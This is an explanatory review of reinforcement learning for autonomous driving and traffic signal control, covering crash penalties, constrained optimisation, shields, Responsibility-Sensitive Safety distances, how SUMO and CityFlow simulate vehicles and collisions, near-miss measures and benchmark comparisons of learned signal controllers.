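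Computing power has grown since 2016, and 4 million trips is now a modest number. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their networks on 630 years of simulated driving, or over two billion trips of nine seconds, in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. However, the trips are spread over many updates, and the policy changes with each one. The simulator also has to get the crash probability right. The 2017 paper argues that a simulator accurate for one driving policy can be wrong for the next, for example if the new policy confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled.

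### Can a large enough penalty make a car safe?

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, some finite penalty for failure makes the best policy avoid failure wherever it can be avoided, and that any larger penalty also works. The proof relies on the set of states from which a system can avoid failure forever. A car doing 20 m/s five metres from a wall hasn't crashed, but it is outside this set because it needs 25 metres to stop, even braking at 8 m/s². The penalty has to be large enough to affect what the car does at the last moment when it can still brake in time.

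*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for a penalty C that the agent pays at every step after a failure:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest ordinary rewards per step, γ is the discount factor, and H is the number of steps within which a doomed state ends in failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, C has to exceed 0.35 when H is 30 and 19 when H is 300.

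These penalties are small because both results concern systems in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Every action is therefore either safe or unsafe, and the penalty only has to make the unsafe ones worse than the safe ones. On a real road every trip carries some risk, so the penalty affects how much risk the vehicle accepts, and it can be too high as well as too low.

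Suppose that, before subtracting the crash penalty r, a careful trip is worth 1, a hurried trip 1.1 and staying parked 0. A skilled driver crashes once in 10 million careful trips and once in a million hurried ones. For this driver, the careful trip is the best choice if r is between about 111,000 and 10 million. But a beginner that crashes on 30 per cent of even its most careful trips does best by staying parked whenever r is above about 3.3, so any penalty in the skilled driver's range would teach it not to drive.

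Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this happens in training. A car that acts at random hits the edge of the road far more often than it reaches its goal, so the critic's estimates become too pessimistic. Training then makes acceleration less likely, and the car learns to stand still. More random exploration early on can prevent this. Another option is to give no penalty and remove a car when it collides, so that it loses its chance of the +1, but then crashing scores the same as never setting out.

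Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Sisask and colleagues give each simulated car a random penalty weight and include that weight in the network's input, so the same network learns to drive both carefully and carelessly. For testing, they set the weight to its maximum. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies the weights from car to car, and it leaves crashed cars in place as obstacles for the others.

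*ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state, since a smaller one allows unsafe behaviour and a larger one can slow learning. Massiani and colleagues also expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, although their theory allows any larger one. The effects of too small a penalty may appear only late in training. In a highway simulation in *BXRL* (2026), a car first learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane, and its survival rate rose from 4 to 85 per cent. It then learned to speed up, and it hit other cars more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the added penalties.

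### Penalties, budgets and shields

Other methods limit risk separately from the reward. Suppose overtaking adds 0.5 to a car's return but leads to a crash once in 10,000 attempts. The table compares what the best policy does under each method, assuming the rest of the trip carries no risk.

| Method | How it treats the risk | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1,000 | Expected loss of 0.1 | Always overtakes |
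| Penalty of 10,000 | Expected loss of 1 | Never overtakes |
| Budget of one crash per 100,000 trips | Limits the average number of crashes | Overtakes on at most one trip in ten |
| Shield | Blocks any action that can lead to a crash in its model | Overtakes only if the model contains no such crash |

The third row is constrained optimisation. In the notation of Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the task is to

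maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return of policy π, J_C its expected total cost, here the number of crashes per trip, and d the budget. Designers can state the crash rate they accept and don't have to guess at a price. For teams, Zheng and Gu (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving*, give each vehicle its own budgets.

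A common way to solve the problem is to maximise J_R − λ(J_C − d), raising the penalty weight λ when crashes exceed the budget and lowering it when they fall below. Hazra and colleagues report that crashes tend to swing above and below the budget under such methods. Methods that push an unsafe policy back within the limit after each update need more computation and may not find the best policy. Hazra and colleagues instead give the policy a small bonus for staying under budget, which levels off so that extra caution gains little. They warn that without this ceiling, the agent can become so cautious that it never reaches its goal. They tested their method on simulated robots, not traffic.

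A budget limits only the average, so a car could use all of it at one dangerous junction. The rare-event problem also remains, because checking a budget of one crash per 100,000 trips takes hundreds of thousands of trips.

### Fixed rules under a learned driver

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2016) split driving between a learned policy and a planner that doesn't learn. The policy picks "Desires": a target speed, a position across the lanes, and whether to give way to, go ahead of or keep clear of each other vehicle. The planner then searches for the path over the next second that best fits these Desires. For example, it penalizes a path that reaches a crossing point less than half a second after a vehicle the car should give way to. The path must also meet hard constraints, such as never leaving the road or coming close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

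Learning therefore affects comfort and tactics, and the planner keeps the car from colliding. The planner is only as reliable as its predictions of what others will do. A path that is clear for one second can also lead to a situation where no path is clear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used proprietary software to show the method on a stretch of road where cars merge from both sides, and presented it as a demonstration, not a reproducible experiment.

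### Shields for several vehicles

A shield avoids dead ends by checking further ahead. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) build one before training, using a safety rule and a rough model of the environment to compute the set of states from which the agents can keep to the rule indefinitely. During training, the shield checks every joint action and replaces any that would lead out of this set with a safe one, changing as few agents' actions as possible. It then penalises the agents whose actions it changed.

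In one example, two agents on a small grid get a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −1 for colliding. The −1 alone doesn't prevent collisions while the agents explore, but adding a shield prevents them from the start.

A single shield for all vehicles soon becomes too large, because the number of joint actions multiplies with each added vehicle. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues therefore also use several shields, each covering part of the map, and agents pass from one to the next as they move. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a variant in which an agent's shield merges only with those of nearby agents, which reduces communication.

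Minimum greens and clearance intervals are a simple shield for traffic lights. Vehicles are harder to shield because the shield can't control human drivers. If its model of those drivers covers everything they might do, the shield will block almost any movement, but with a narrower model the guarantee fails when a driver does something the model leaves out.

### The safe following distance

In a 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye described Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which makes explicit what a car may assume about others. They point out that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot guarantee that no one will hit it, and that avoiding all such situations would mean staying in the car park. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash. Its five rules cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in recklessly, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding any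 accident that a car can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a gap large enough for the worst case that a driver may reasonably expect. The rear car is travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f when the front car suddenly brakes at its hardest rate, b_max. The rear car doesn't react for a response time ρ, during which it may be accelerating at rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, which is lower than b_max.

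- During the response time the rear car covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
- While braking it covers a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).
- The front car covers v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops.

Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is the slower one from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The minimum safe distance is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

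d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

The paper leaves the values to regulators, so the ones here are only illustrative. Both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts braking and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car covers 25 metres while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 40 metres, or two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

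When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to brake at b_min or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again. The paper proves that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each and follows the lowest. The calculation therefore doesn't grow exponentially with the number of vehicles, as a central shield's does.

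The proof depends on the assumed braking rates. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 metres less, and a rear car at the minimum distance could hit it. A regulator could cover any braking rate by treating the front car as stationary, but the safe distance would then be 65 metres, and according to the paper, traffic could not flow normally under such a rule.

### How a team reward spreads blame

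RSS holds a car responsible if it failed to respond properly to a dangerous situation, whereas a team reward doesn't assign responsibility. Suppose car A cuts in front of B, B brakes hard, and C runs into B. If each car is scored only for its own collisions, B and C get −1 each and A gets 0, although A started it. If the team reward is the sum of all the scores, every car gets −2, including A, so A has a reason to avoid causing crashes that it isn't part of.

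On a road with 50 cars, however, 47 others get the same −2 for a crash they had nothing to do with. If each car independently causes a crash with probability p, and each crash lowers the score by r, the variance is roughly pr² for a car's own score and 50pr² for the team score. One car's caution has the same effect on both scores, so detecting that effect takes about 50 times as many trips under the team reward, on top of the millions that rare crashes already require.

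With a team reward, one car's arrival can also offset another's collision. If each arrival earns +1 and each collision −1, a group of ten cars scores 6 when eight arrive and two crash, but only 5 when five arrive and five are still waiting.

The shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalises only the agents it corrects, which gives a much clearer signal. If one agent is standing still and another is about to move into it, the shield stops and penalises only the moving one. But when two neighbouring agents move towards each other, the shield can redirect either one, so which one it penalises depends on how the program breaks ties.

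Penalizing only avoidable crashes has a different problem, because designers have to decide what a car could reasonably have done. If they count only crashes that a car caused, the reward gives it no incentive to brake for someone else's mistake, which is why RSS has its fifth rule. Designers could measure each car's part in a crash by rerunning the scene with that car's action changed, much as Psarou and colleagues measured the delay that each car caused on its route. That would take at least one extra simulation for each car involved, and designers would again have to choose a default action for comparison.

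## How SUMO, CityFlow and driving simulators work

Most research on learned traffic control uses microscopic simulators, programs that move each vehicle separately at each time step. Real streets can't supply enough experience for training. In *PyTSC*, Bokade and Jin (2024) trained each signal controller on 6,000 hours of simulated traffic, which would take 250 days to collect at a real junction.

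Two open-source simulators dominate research on traffic lights. SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), from the German Aerospace Center, models traffic in detail, and transport researchers use it widely. CityFlow, introduced in 2019, leaves out much of that detail to make learning faster.

### One simulated second

A simulation starts from a map of lanes and junctions and a list of vehicles, each with a route and a departure time. At each step, usually one second long, the program adds the vehicles that are due if the road has space for them. Researchers often don't know the true departure times. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (Alsaqabi, 2026) uses hourly traffic counts from Kuwait, which don't show whether the cars came evenly or in platoons.

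In Bokade and Jin's setup, each signal then receives the number of vehicles in the last 50 metres of its incoming lanes, their average speed and how many have stopped, along with its current phase. It uses this information to pick the next green phase, and the software inserts a yellow if the phase changes. The signals share a team reward that counts the stopped vehicles in the whole network. Controllers don't make a decision at every simulation step. Bokade and Jin's choose a phase every 5 seconds, and the default in *Libsignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2023) is every 10 seconds.

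In each one-second step, SUMO updates the traffic lights and then moves the cars. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, all vehicles choose their speeds at the same time, based on where everyone was in the previous step, so a driver's reaction time is at least one step. But SUMO handles lane changes one car at a time, starting at the front of the road, so each driver already knows what the cars ahead have done.

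### The safe-speed rule

SUMO's default rule for following another car goes back to the physicist Stefan Krauss. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, give its basic idea: a car should go no faster than a speed from which it could still stop if the car ahead braked to a halt. In symbols,

v²/(2b) + vτ ≤ V²/(2b) + g

Here v is the follower's speed, V the leader's speed, b the braking rate of both cars, τ the time headway in seconds and g the gap. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop, including what it covers during the headway. The right side is the distance it has. The highest speed that meets the condition is

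v_safe = −bτ + √((bτ)² + V² + 2bg)

Suppose the follower is doing 14 m/s (50 km/h) and the leader 10 m/s, with 12 metres between their bumpers. SUMO reserves 2.5 metres by default as the distance between two stopped cars, which leaves g = 9.5. SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page gives a default braking rate of 4.5 m/s² for passenger cars. With a headway of one second,

v_safe = −4.5 + √(20.25 + 100 + 85.5) ≈ 9.8 m/s

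The follower must slow by 4.2 m/s within the second, just inside its braking limit. Current versions of SUMO calculate braking distances in whole time steps instead of using this formula, but the result here is almost the same.

The safe speed is only an upper limit. A car also can't exceed its top speed or accelerate faster than its engine allows, and SUMO then subtracts a random amount for imperfect driving:

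new speed = min(v + aΔt, v_safe, v_max) − aΔt × εξ

where a is the maximum acceleration, Δt the length of a step, ε the strength of the imperfection and ξ a random number between 0 and 1. With a = 2.6 m/s² and ε = 0.5, a car can end up as much as 1.3 m/s slower than it could safely go.

In steady traffic at 20 m/s, SUMO's rule lets a car follow at 20 metres plus the reserved 2.5. That is a little over half the 40 metres that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety required at the same speed in the earlier example. Most of the difference arises because the earlier example assumed that the front car could brake twice as hard as the rear one, while in SUMO's rule both are assumed to brake equally hard.

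Krauss proved that cars following a simplified form of this rule never crash if three conditions hold. The time step must be no longer than the headway. The cars must start in a safe state, so SUMO needs separate checks when a vehicle enters the road or changes lane. The leader must also be able to brake at least as hard as the follower, because a follower with stronger brakes can hit the leader before either car stops. Suppose two cars travel at 12 m/s, one metre apart. The leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the follower reacts after one second and brakes at 6 m/s². Each needs 24 metres to stop, so the follower should end up one metre behind the leader. But after two seconds the leader has covered 18 metres and the follower 21, so the cars would already have collided. SUMO avoids this by having the follower assume that the leader brakes as hard as the follower can, which makes it keep a longer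 distance than it strictly needs.

### SUMO and CityFlow compared

CityFlow's traffic lights are only red or green, and it has no pedestrian signals. Its vehicles pick a lane that suits their route and mostly stay in it, and they don't slow down at random. Mei and colleagues list these differences from SUMO and add that SUMO can model collisions and drivers who change route during a trip.

*CityFlow* (2019) reports that its simulator runs more than twenty times as fast as SUMO. How much of this advantage remains depends on how the learning program connects to SUMO. The older interface, TraCI, passes every command between two separate programs, while Libsumo runs SUMO inside the learning program. The table gives the times, in seconds, that Mei and colleagues measured at two isolated junctions for a fixed-time controller and for IDQN, a controller that learns only from its own junction.

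| Junction and controller | CityFlow | SUMO with Libsumo | SUMO with TraCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityFlow test junction, fixed-time | 5.8 | 6.0 | 73.7 |
| CityFlow test junction, IDQN | 2,462 | 3,692 | 30,280 |
| Cologne, fixed-time | 3.3 | 4.4 | 133.6 |
| Cologne, IDQN | 1,642 | 2,649 | 11,243 |

With TraCI, training IDQN took 7 to 12 times as long in SUMO as in CityFlow. With Libsumo, it took about 1.5 times as long. But on a map of Manhattan with 196 junctions, Mei and colleagues could not train any learned controller in SUMO within an acceptable time, while in CityFlow they could. Erdmann and Wagner note that only about a third of SUMO's computing time goes into updating speeds. The rest goes into junctions and lane changes, which CityFlow simplifies.

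SUMO has also been updated more recently than CityFlow. According to SUMO's *ChangeLog*, version 1.27.1 of June 2026 was still the latest release in late November. Version 1.27.0, released a month earlier, changed the default speed and lane with which vehicles enter the road. Banse (2026), in *Eclipse SUMO 1.27.0 Is Now Available!*, says that this lets vehicles enter at a much higher rate, especially on roads with several lanes. An old, unedited test scenario can therefore produce heavier traffic in the new version. CityFlow has no numbered releases, and its page on the open-source software index ecosyste.ms (*CityFlow*) dates the last change to August 2025. Its code is therefore stable, but a paper that names only CityFlow doesn't identify the version it used.

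### Libraries for training signal controllers

Training a controller in either simulator requires road maps, traffic data, older controllers to compare against, and code that turns the simulator's output into observations and rewards. Three libraries supply most of this.

RESCO, published in 2021, works only with SUMO. It includes scenarios based on the German cities of Cologne and Ingolstadt and inserts the yellow signals itself. Its developers tested it with SUMO 1.9, released long before SUMO changed how vehicles enter the simulation.

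LibSignal, by Mei and colleagues, runs on both SUMO and CityFlow and converts maps and traffic files from one format to the other. It contains nine datasets, three conventional controllers and seven learned ones.

PyTSC, by Bokade and Jin, also runs on both SUMO and CityFlow. Its main purpose is to connect the simulators to existing software for centralised training with decentralised execution. Part of its published comparison looks wrong. In SUMO, three different rule-based controllers have the same queue length, delay and travel time to two decimal places, on both a four-junction and a nine-junction grid, while in CityFlow their results differ. The three controllers probably weren't running as intended in SUMO, so the learned controllers' lead over them there is doubtful.

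### The same controller in two simulators

Mei and colleagues ran the same controllers on the same roads and traffic in both simulators, first with the original settings and then after adjusting the simulators to match each other. Among other changes, they turned off rerouting in SUMO and made the signal intervals equal. The table gives average travel times in seconds for some of the conventional controllers. MaxPressure favours the phase with the most cars waiting upstream relative to downstream. SOTL (self-organising traffic lights) changes phase once enough cars are waiting at red.

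| Controller and place | CityFlow, before | SUMO, before | CityFlow, after | SUMO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time, Hangzhou | 689 | 301 | 628 | 573 |
| MaxPressure, Hangzhou | 365 | 255 | 362 | 348 |
| Fixed-time, Cologne | 157 | 240 | 175 | 240 |
| SOTL, Cologne | 1,357 | 66 | 1,187 | 1,219 |

Before the adjustment, SOTL was either one of the best controllers at the Cologne junction or performed very badly, depending on the simulator. Afterwards it performed very badly whichever simulator was used. This doesn't prove that it would fail on a real street in Cologne, because Mei and colleagues matched the simulators to each other and not to measured traffic, so the results could agree and still be wrong.

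Mei and colleagues conclude that travel times differ between simulators but that the ranking of controllers mostly stays the same, with some important exceptions. On a stretch of three junctions in Cologne, IDQN had a shorter average travel time than MaxPressure in CityFlow (50 seconds against 54) but a longer one in SUMO (81 against 74). A researcher who used only CityFlow would have reported that learning helped there. Bokade and Jin also found that, on their grids, central training cut queues in SUMO but made little difference in CityFlow, which they attribute to CityFlow's simpler traffic.

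### Simulators for driving

SUMO and CityFlow treat a car mainly as a point moving along a lane, which is enough for controlling traffic lights but not for teaching a car to steer. Driving simulators let the car choose its steering and acceleration. Most of those used for self-play represent each road user as a box with a position, a heading and a speed, and pass these numbers directly to the car's policy.

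Waymax, which Waymo released in 2023, loads nine-second scenes that Waymo's cars recorded on real roads. It runs on the same kind of chips as the learning program, so it can simulate many scenes at once. The other road users can replay their recorded movements, but then they don't react to the learning car. If the learning car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind drives into it, and the simulator registers a collision that a human driver would have avoided. Waymax can also give the other cars a simple rule for following the one in front, which solves this problem but makes them behave less like people.

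PufferDrive also uses recorded scenes, but its main use is self-play at very high speed. The cars react to each other, but only in ways the policy has learned.

MetaDrive generates roads from pieces such as curves, roundabouts and junctions, so a policy can't just memorise a few maps. Its multi-agent scenes include a toll gate and a narrowing road. Traffic on the generated roads follows fixed rules, and MetaDrive can also import recorded scenes.

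None of these three simulators properly tests whether a car notices a pedestrian in the dark, because the policy is normally given the pedestrian's position. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video game engine, generates what the car's cameras, lidar and radar would pick up in different weather and light, so a test can include perception errors. This makes it much slower, and training dozens of cars together in it takes a lot of computing power. Its images still differ from real ones, and the people on its streets follow scripts.

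The simulators differ in which dangers the surrounding traffic can create:

| Simulator | Other drivers run red lights | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | If the researcher turns it on | Yes | Yes |
| CityFlow | No | No | No |
| Waymax | Only if the recorded driver did | From recordings | From recordings |
| PufferDrive | If the learned policy does | From recordings | From recordings |
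| MetaDrive | Only in imported scenes | In imported scenes | In imported scenes |
| CARLA | If the researcher turns it on | Yes | Yes |

Even when a simulator includes these dangers, how much they count depends on the scoring. In its first two versions, the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark for self-driving software, multiplied a car's score for a route by 0.5 for every pedestrian it hit and by 0.7 for every red light it ran. Running two red lights therefore lowered the score slightly more than hitting one pedestrian.

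### How collisions happen in SUMO

By default, SUMO's drivers keep a safe distance, stop at red and give way. A signal controller that trains there will rarely cause a crash, however badly it behaves. Erdmann and Wagner call this freedom from crashes a "show-stopper" for anyone who wants to model safety, and describe how to get around it. Together with SUMO's own documentation, they name several ways in which cars can still collide:

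- The headway τ is shorter than the time step, so a car keeps its speed for longer than the safety rule allows for.
- The researcher adds random errors to how drivers judge the gap and the speed of the car ahead.
- Drivers misjudge how hard the car ahead can brake.
- Some drivers enter the junction after the light has turned red, or ignore traffic that has priority.
- The yellow is too short for the approach speed, so a car brakes very hard and the one behind hits it.
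- The signals show green to streams of traffic that cross each other.
- An outside program sets a car's speed or lane directly and turns off SUMO's safety checks.

The last item affects research on self-driving vehicles because, while the checks are on, SUMO overrides any dangerous speed the learned policy chooses. The checks work like the shields described earlier, so a run without collisions is weak evidence of what the policy would do without them.

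### What counts as a collision, and what happens next

By default, SUMO registers a collision when the gap between two cars on the same road falls below the 2.5-metre minimum, even if they never touch. This helps its developers find faults in the driving model, but it would inflate crash counts. Researchers can change a setting so that only contact counts as a collision.

SUMO doesn't detect collisions inside junctions unless the researcher turns on an extra check, and even then it ignores junctions of the type "unregulated". Without this check, if a faulty controller gave green to two crossing streams, cars could drive through each other in the middle of the junction, and SUMO would record only collisions that happened after they left it. A study that reports no collisions therefore also has to state whether this check was on.

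After a collision, SUMO by default takes the rear car off the road and puts it back further along its route, which the manual calls teleporting. This leaves no wreck in the lane and no queue behind it, so the crash barely affects travel times. Researchers can have the cars stand still for a while before this happens. When a car hits a pedestrian, SUMO only issues a warning by default.

Jammed cars teleport as well. If the first car in a queue at a junction stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, SUMO treats this as gridlock and moves the car to the next free stretch of its route, or holds it outside the network until there is room. Gridlock in a simulation often comes from a mistake in the map or from two cars blocking each other's lane change, so teleporting keeps one fault from ruining a whole run. It can also make a bad controller look better than it is. If a signal never served a side street,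 a car would still leave that street about every five minutes, and the longest waits would look too short. Mei and colleagues turned teleporting off for their comparison. Researchers who leave it on can report the number of teleports, which SUMO can include in its output.

### Measuring near misses

Because simulators produce few crashes, researchers often use surrogate safety measures such as time-to-collision. SUMO's *SSM Device* page describes a tool that records several of them for chosen vehicles.

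For one car following another, time-to-collision is the gap divided by the difference in speed. The cars in the example above, travelling at 14 and 10 m/s and 12 metres apart, have a time-to-collision of 12/(14 − 10) = 3 seconds. SUMO's default threshold for logging a conflict is also 3 seconds, so this case is borderline.

At a crossing, time-to-collision applies only if two cars would be in the crossing area at the same time. If one car needs 2.5 seconds to clear the area and another is 20 metres from it, travelling at 10 m/s, the second would arrive after 2 seconds, while the first is still there, so the time-to-collision is 2 seconds.

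Post-encroachment time is the actual time between one car leaving the crossing area and the next one entering it. If the first car leaves at 5.0 seconds and the second enters at 6.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds, which is below SUMO's default threshold of 2 seconds. SUMO doesn't calculate it for cars that follow each other.

Required deceleration is the braking rate the car behind would need to avoid hitting the one ahead:

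(speed difference)²/(2 × gap)

For the same two cars, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash is 16/24, or about 0.7 m/s². This is far below SUMO's threshold of 3 m/s² and about as gentle as taking one's foot off the accelerator. A variant that allows the driver one second to react before braking gives 1.0 m/s².

The Krauss rule had the same car brake at 4.2 m/s². Required deceleration is much lower because it is calculated as if the leader will keep going at 10 m/s, whereas the Krauss rule allows enough distance to brake if the leader stops. None of these measures reflects how bad a crash would be. Two cars at 34 and 30 m/s, again 12 metres apart, have the same time-to-collision and required deceleration as the slower pair, although a crash at that speed could be much worse.

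SUMO's tool records conflicts only between vehicles, so it misses a car that passes close to a pedestrian. It also leaves out sideways conflicts between neighbouring lanes, so a policy that squeezed between lanes could score well on all of its measures. It treats all crossing lanes as if they met at right angles.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

In a project that ended in 2007, FHWA developed a program called SSAM, which finds conflicts in the output of traffic simulators. It was meant to judge the safety of junctions before they are built, when there are no crashes to count. FHWA tested it by simulating the morning peak at 83 signalised junctions in British Columbia, Canada, and comparing the conflicts with recorded crashes. Junctions with more simulated conflicts tended to have more crashes, and the number of conflicts explained about 41 per cent of the variation in crashes. Traffic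 volume alone predicted crashes better. Crossing conflicts, such as a left-turning car meeting oncoming traffic, were too rare in the simulations to be of much use, although such crashes are among the more dangerous ones.

Part of the reason is that simulated drivers make few mistakes. Many real crashes at junctions begin with a driver who didn't see the light or misjudged a gap, but a simulator contains such drivers only if a researcher adds them. If the researcher makes one driver in a hundred ignore red lights, the number of conflicts that follow depends directly on that choice. Erdmann and Wagner point out that errors of perception are almost impossible to measure, since an observer sees only how a driver reacts and not what led to it. They expect that turning SUMO's existing options into a full safety model would take considerable work.

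The Canadian test also compared existing junctions that ran under ordinary signal control. A learned controller may change phases in an order that drivers don't expect, and we can't tell from those 83 junctions how they would respond. If the controller's reward includes the conflict count, the link between that count and real danger may weaken further, because the controller can lower the count without lowering the danger. For example, it might hold a side street at red for so long that few simulated cars cross the main road, while on a real street some of the waiting drivers would lose patience and run the light.

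Simulated conflicts are more useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for estimating injuries. If cars in SUMO brake hard twice as often under one signal plan as under another, with the same drivers and traffic, that is a good reason to study the first plan more closely before trying it on a street, but the plan would not necessarily cause twice as many crashes.

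## Simulation experiments on traffic signals

Researchers mostly judge learned signal controllers by delay, comparing queues and travel times on simulated streets with those under older controllers. Far fewer experiments count collisions or near misses, and many of the simulated cities have no pedestrians.

### How a junction agent works

*Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks for Traffic Signal Control* (Ault and Sharon), which introduced the RESCO library, describes how designers set up the agent that controls a junction.

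A traffic signal agent gets its observations from detectors or cameras. For each incoming lane, these can include the queue length, how long the stopped cars have waited, and the number and speed of approaching cars. The distance covered varies by design, from the last 50 metres to the whole road.

The agent picks a phase from a fixed list. In RESCO it chooses every 10 seconds, and if the phase changes, the first 3 seconds are yellow. Some designs give the agent less freedom. Alsaqabi keeps the phases in a fixed order and lets the agent set only the length of each green, between 15 and 60 seconds.

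A signal's reward is usually the negative of the queue length, waiting time or delay at its junction. A city cares more about the average travel time of all its drivers, but one signal's actions barely affect it.

Many designs use deep Q-learning. A network estimates, for each phase, the return the agent can expect if it shows that phase now and chooses well afterwards. The agent then shows the phase with the highest estimate, apart from occasional experiments. After each decision, training moves the estimate towards

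reward + γ × (highest estimate in the next state)

If the estimate for a phase was −130, the reward was −20 and the best estimate afterwards is −100, then with γ at 0.99 the target is −119. The phase was better than expected, so its estimate rises. In independent deep Q-learning (IDQN), each junction has its own network and reward, and treats the other signals as part of the traffic.

### Looking beyond the junction

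An agent that observes only its own queues may send cars into a street that is already full. Pressure is a simple way to account for the next street. It is the number of cars waiting to make a movement minus the number waiting on the street they would enter.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting to drive north onto a road where 2 are queuing, and 15 are waiting to drive east onto a road where 11 are queuing. The pressures are 12 − 2 = 10 and 15 − 11 = 4, so pressure favours the northbound cars although more cars are waiting to go east. If the eastern road has room for 20 cars and its queue isn't moving, only 9 of the 15 could enter it, and the other 6 might block the junction.

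The MaxPressure controller uses pressure in a fixed rule and does not learn. PressLight and MPLight put pressure into the reward, so an agent is penalized when cars pile up on one side of its junction. MPLight also uses pressure as the observation and runs one shared network at every junction. *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning Model for Regional Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Li, Zeng and Yu, 2025) describes a test of this approach on 2,510 simulated signals in Manhattan as the largest experiment to date. However, pressure counts cars, not waiting time, so a single car on a side street adds at most 1 no matter how long it has waited.

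CoLight gives each agent its neighbours' observations as well as its own and uses attention to weigh them. The network scores each neighbour's relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to one. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 for four neighbours, the usual softmax formula gives weights of about 61, 22, 8 and 8 per cent. The weights change with the traffic, so a neighbour about to release a platoon can count for more than a quiet one.

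Value factorisation starts from a team reward. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and the training program combines these estimates into one for the whole team. VDN adds them up. QMIX combines them more flexibly, but the team's estimate must never fall when one agent's estimate rises. With either method, each agent can pick its own best action, and together these form the best joint action according to the combined estimate.

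This can go wrong when one signal's best choice depends on another's. In the example of junctions West and East, suppose East's cross street has twelve cars. Then 14 cars are left waiting if both signals show main, 12 if West shows main and East side, 22 if West shows side and East main, and 10 if both show side. If training samples the four pairs equally often and adds up the two agents' estimates, West's main phase leaves 13 cars on average and its side phase 16. West therefore picks main and East picks side, which leaves 12 cars waiting instead of 10. QMIX can't represent these numbers exactly either, because West should show side only if East does.

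CoordLight, by Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, combines several of these ideas. For each lane, the agent sees six numbers:

- the cars standing in the queue
- the cars that have just entered the lane
- the cars that have just left it
- the cars still moving
- the distance from the end of the queue to the first moving car
- the number of cars close behind that car

The last two help it predict how much the queue will grow. Attention weighs the neighbours' observations, and during training a critic also receives the phases the neighbours chose. The reward is the negative of the queue lengths on the roads into and out of the junction. A queue between two junctions therefore counts towards both agents' rewards, making this a kind of neighbourhood reward.

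### Results on delay

Earlier papers had tested their controllers on different networks, so Ault and Sharon ran several of them on the same six, which cover a single junction, a corridor and a wider region in each of Ingolstadt and Cologne. They compared MPLight with FMA2C, in which manager agents set goals for regions and junction agents try to meet them, and with IDQN and IPPO, whose agents learn independently. IPPO adjusts its policy directly instead of choosing actions by their estimated values. The table gives the average delay in seconds in each method's best training episode.

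| Controller | Ingolstadt junction | Ingolstadt corridor | Ingolstadt region | Cologne junction | Cologne corridor | Cologne region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDQN | 21 | 31 | 60 | 26 | 24 | 22 |
| IPPO | 20 | 31 | 68 | 55 | 22 | 21 |
| MPLight | 28 | 48 | 78 | 29 | 84 | 60 |
| FMA2C | 25 | 49 | 90 | 30 | 25 | 33 |

One of the two independent methods had the lowest delay on every road network. Ault and Sharon first tested their versions of MPLight and FMA2C to check that they worked. FMA2C beat IDQN by 44 per cent on an artificial grid like the one in the original FMA2C paper, and MPLight beat MaxPressure by 11 per cent on another grid, close to the published 13 per cent. Both methods lost their advantage on the irregular streets of real cities. Ault and Sharon suspect that MPLight does worse there because one neural network has to control junctions with very different layouts.

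Unstable methods look better than they are when judged by their best episode. On the Ingolstadt region, MPLight's delay was 78 seconds in its best episode but over 200 seconds by the end of training. IPPO also did not stabilize on two of the networks. Over the last ten episodes, IDQN performed best on every network except the Cologne region.

*Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, a later study by Ault and Sharon, tested nine general-purpose algorithms on RESCO's four multi-junction networks. Three were independent learners, and six used centralised training with decentralised execution. QMIX failed to learn a stable policy on any network, and so did COMA, which estimates each agent's own contribution to the team's result. Only independent methods succeeded on the Ingolstadt region. VDN came close to IDQN on the Cologne region,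 which has less than half as many junctions.

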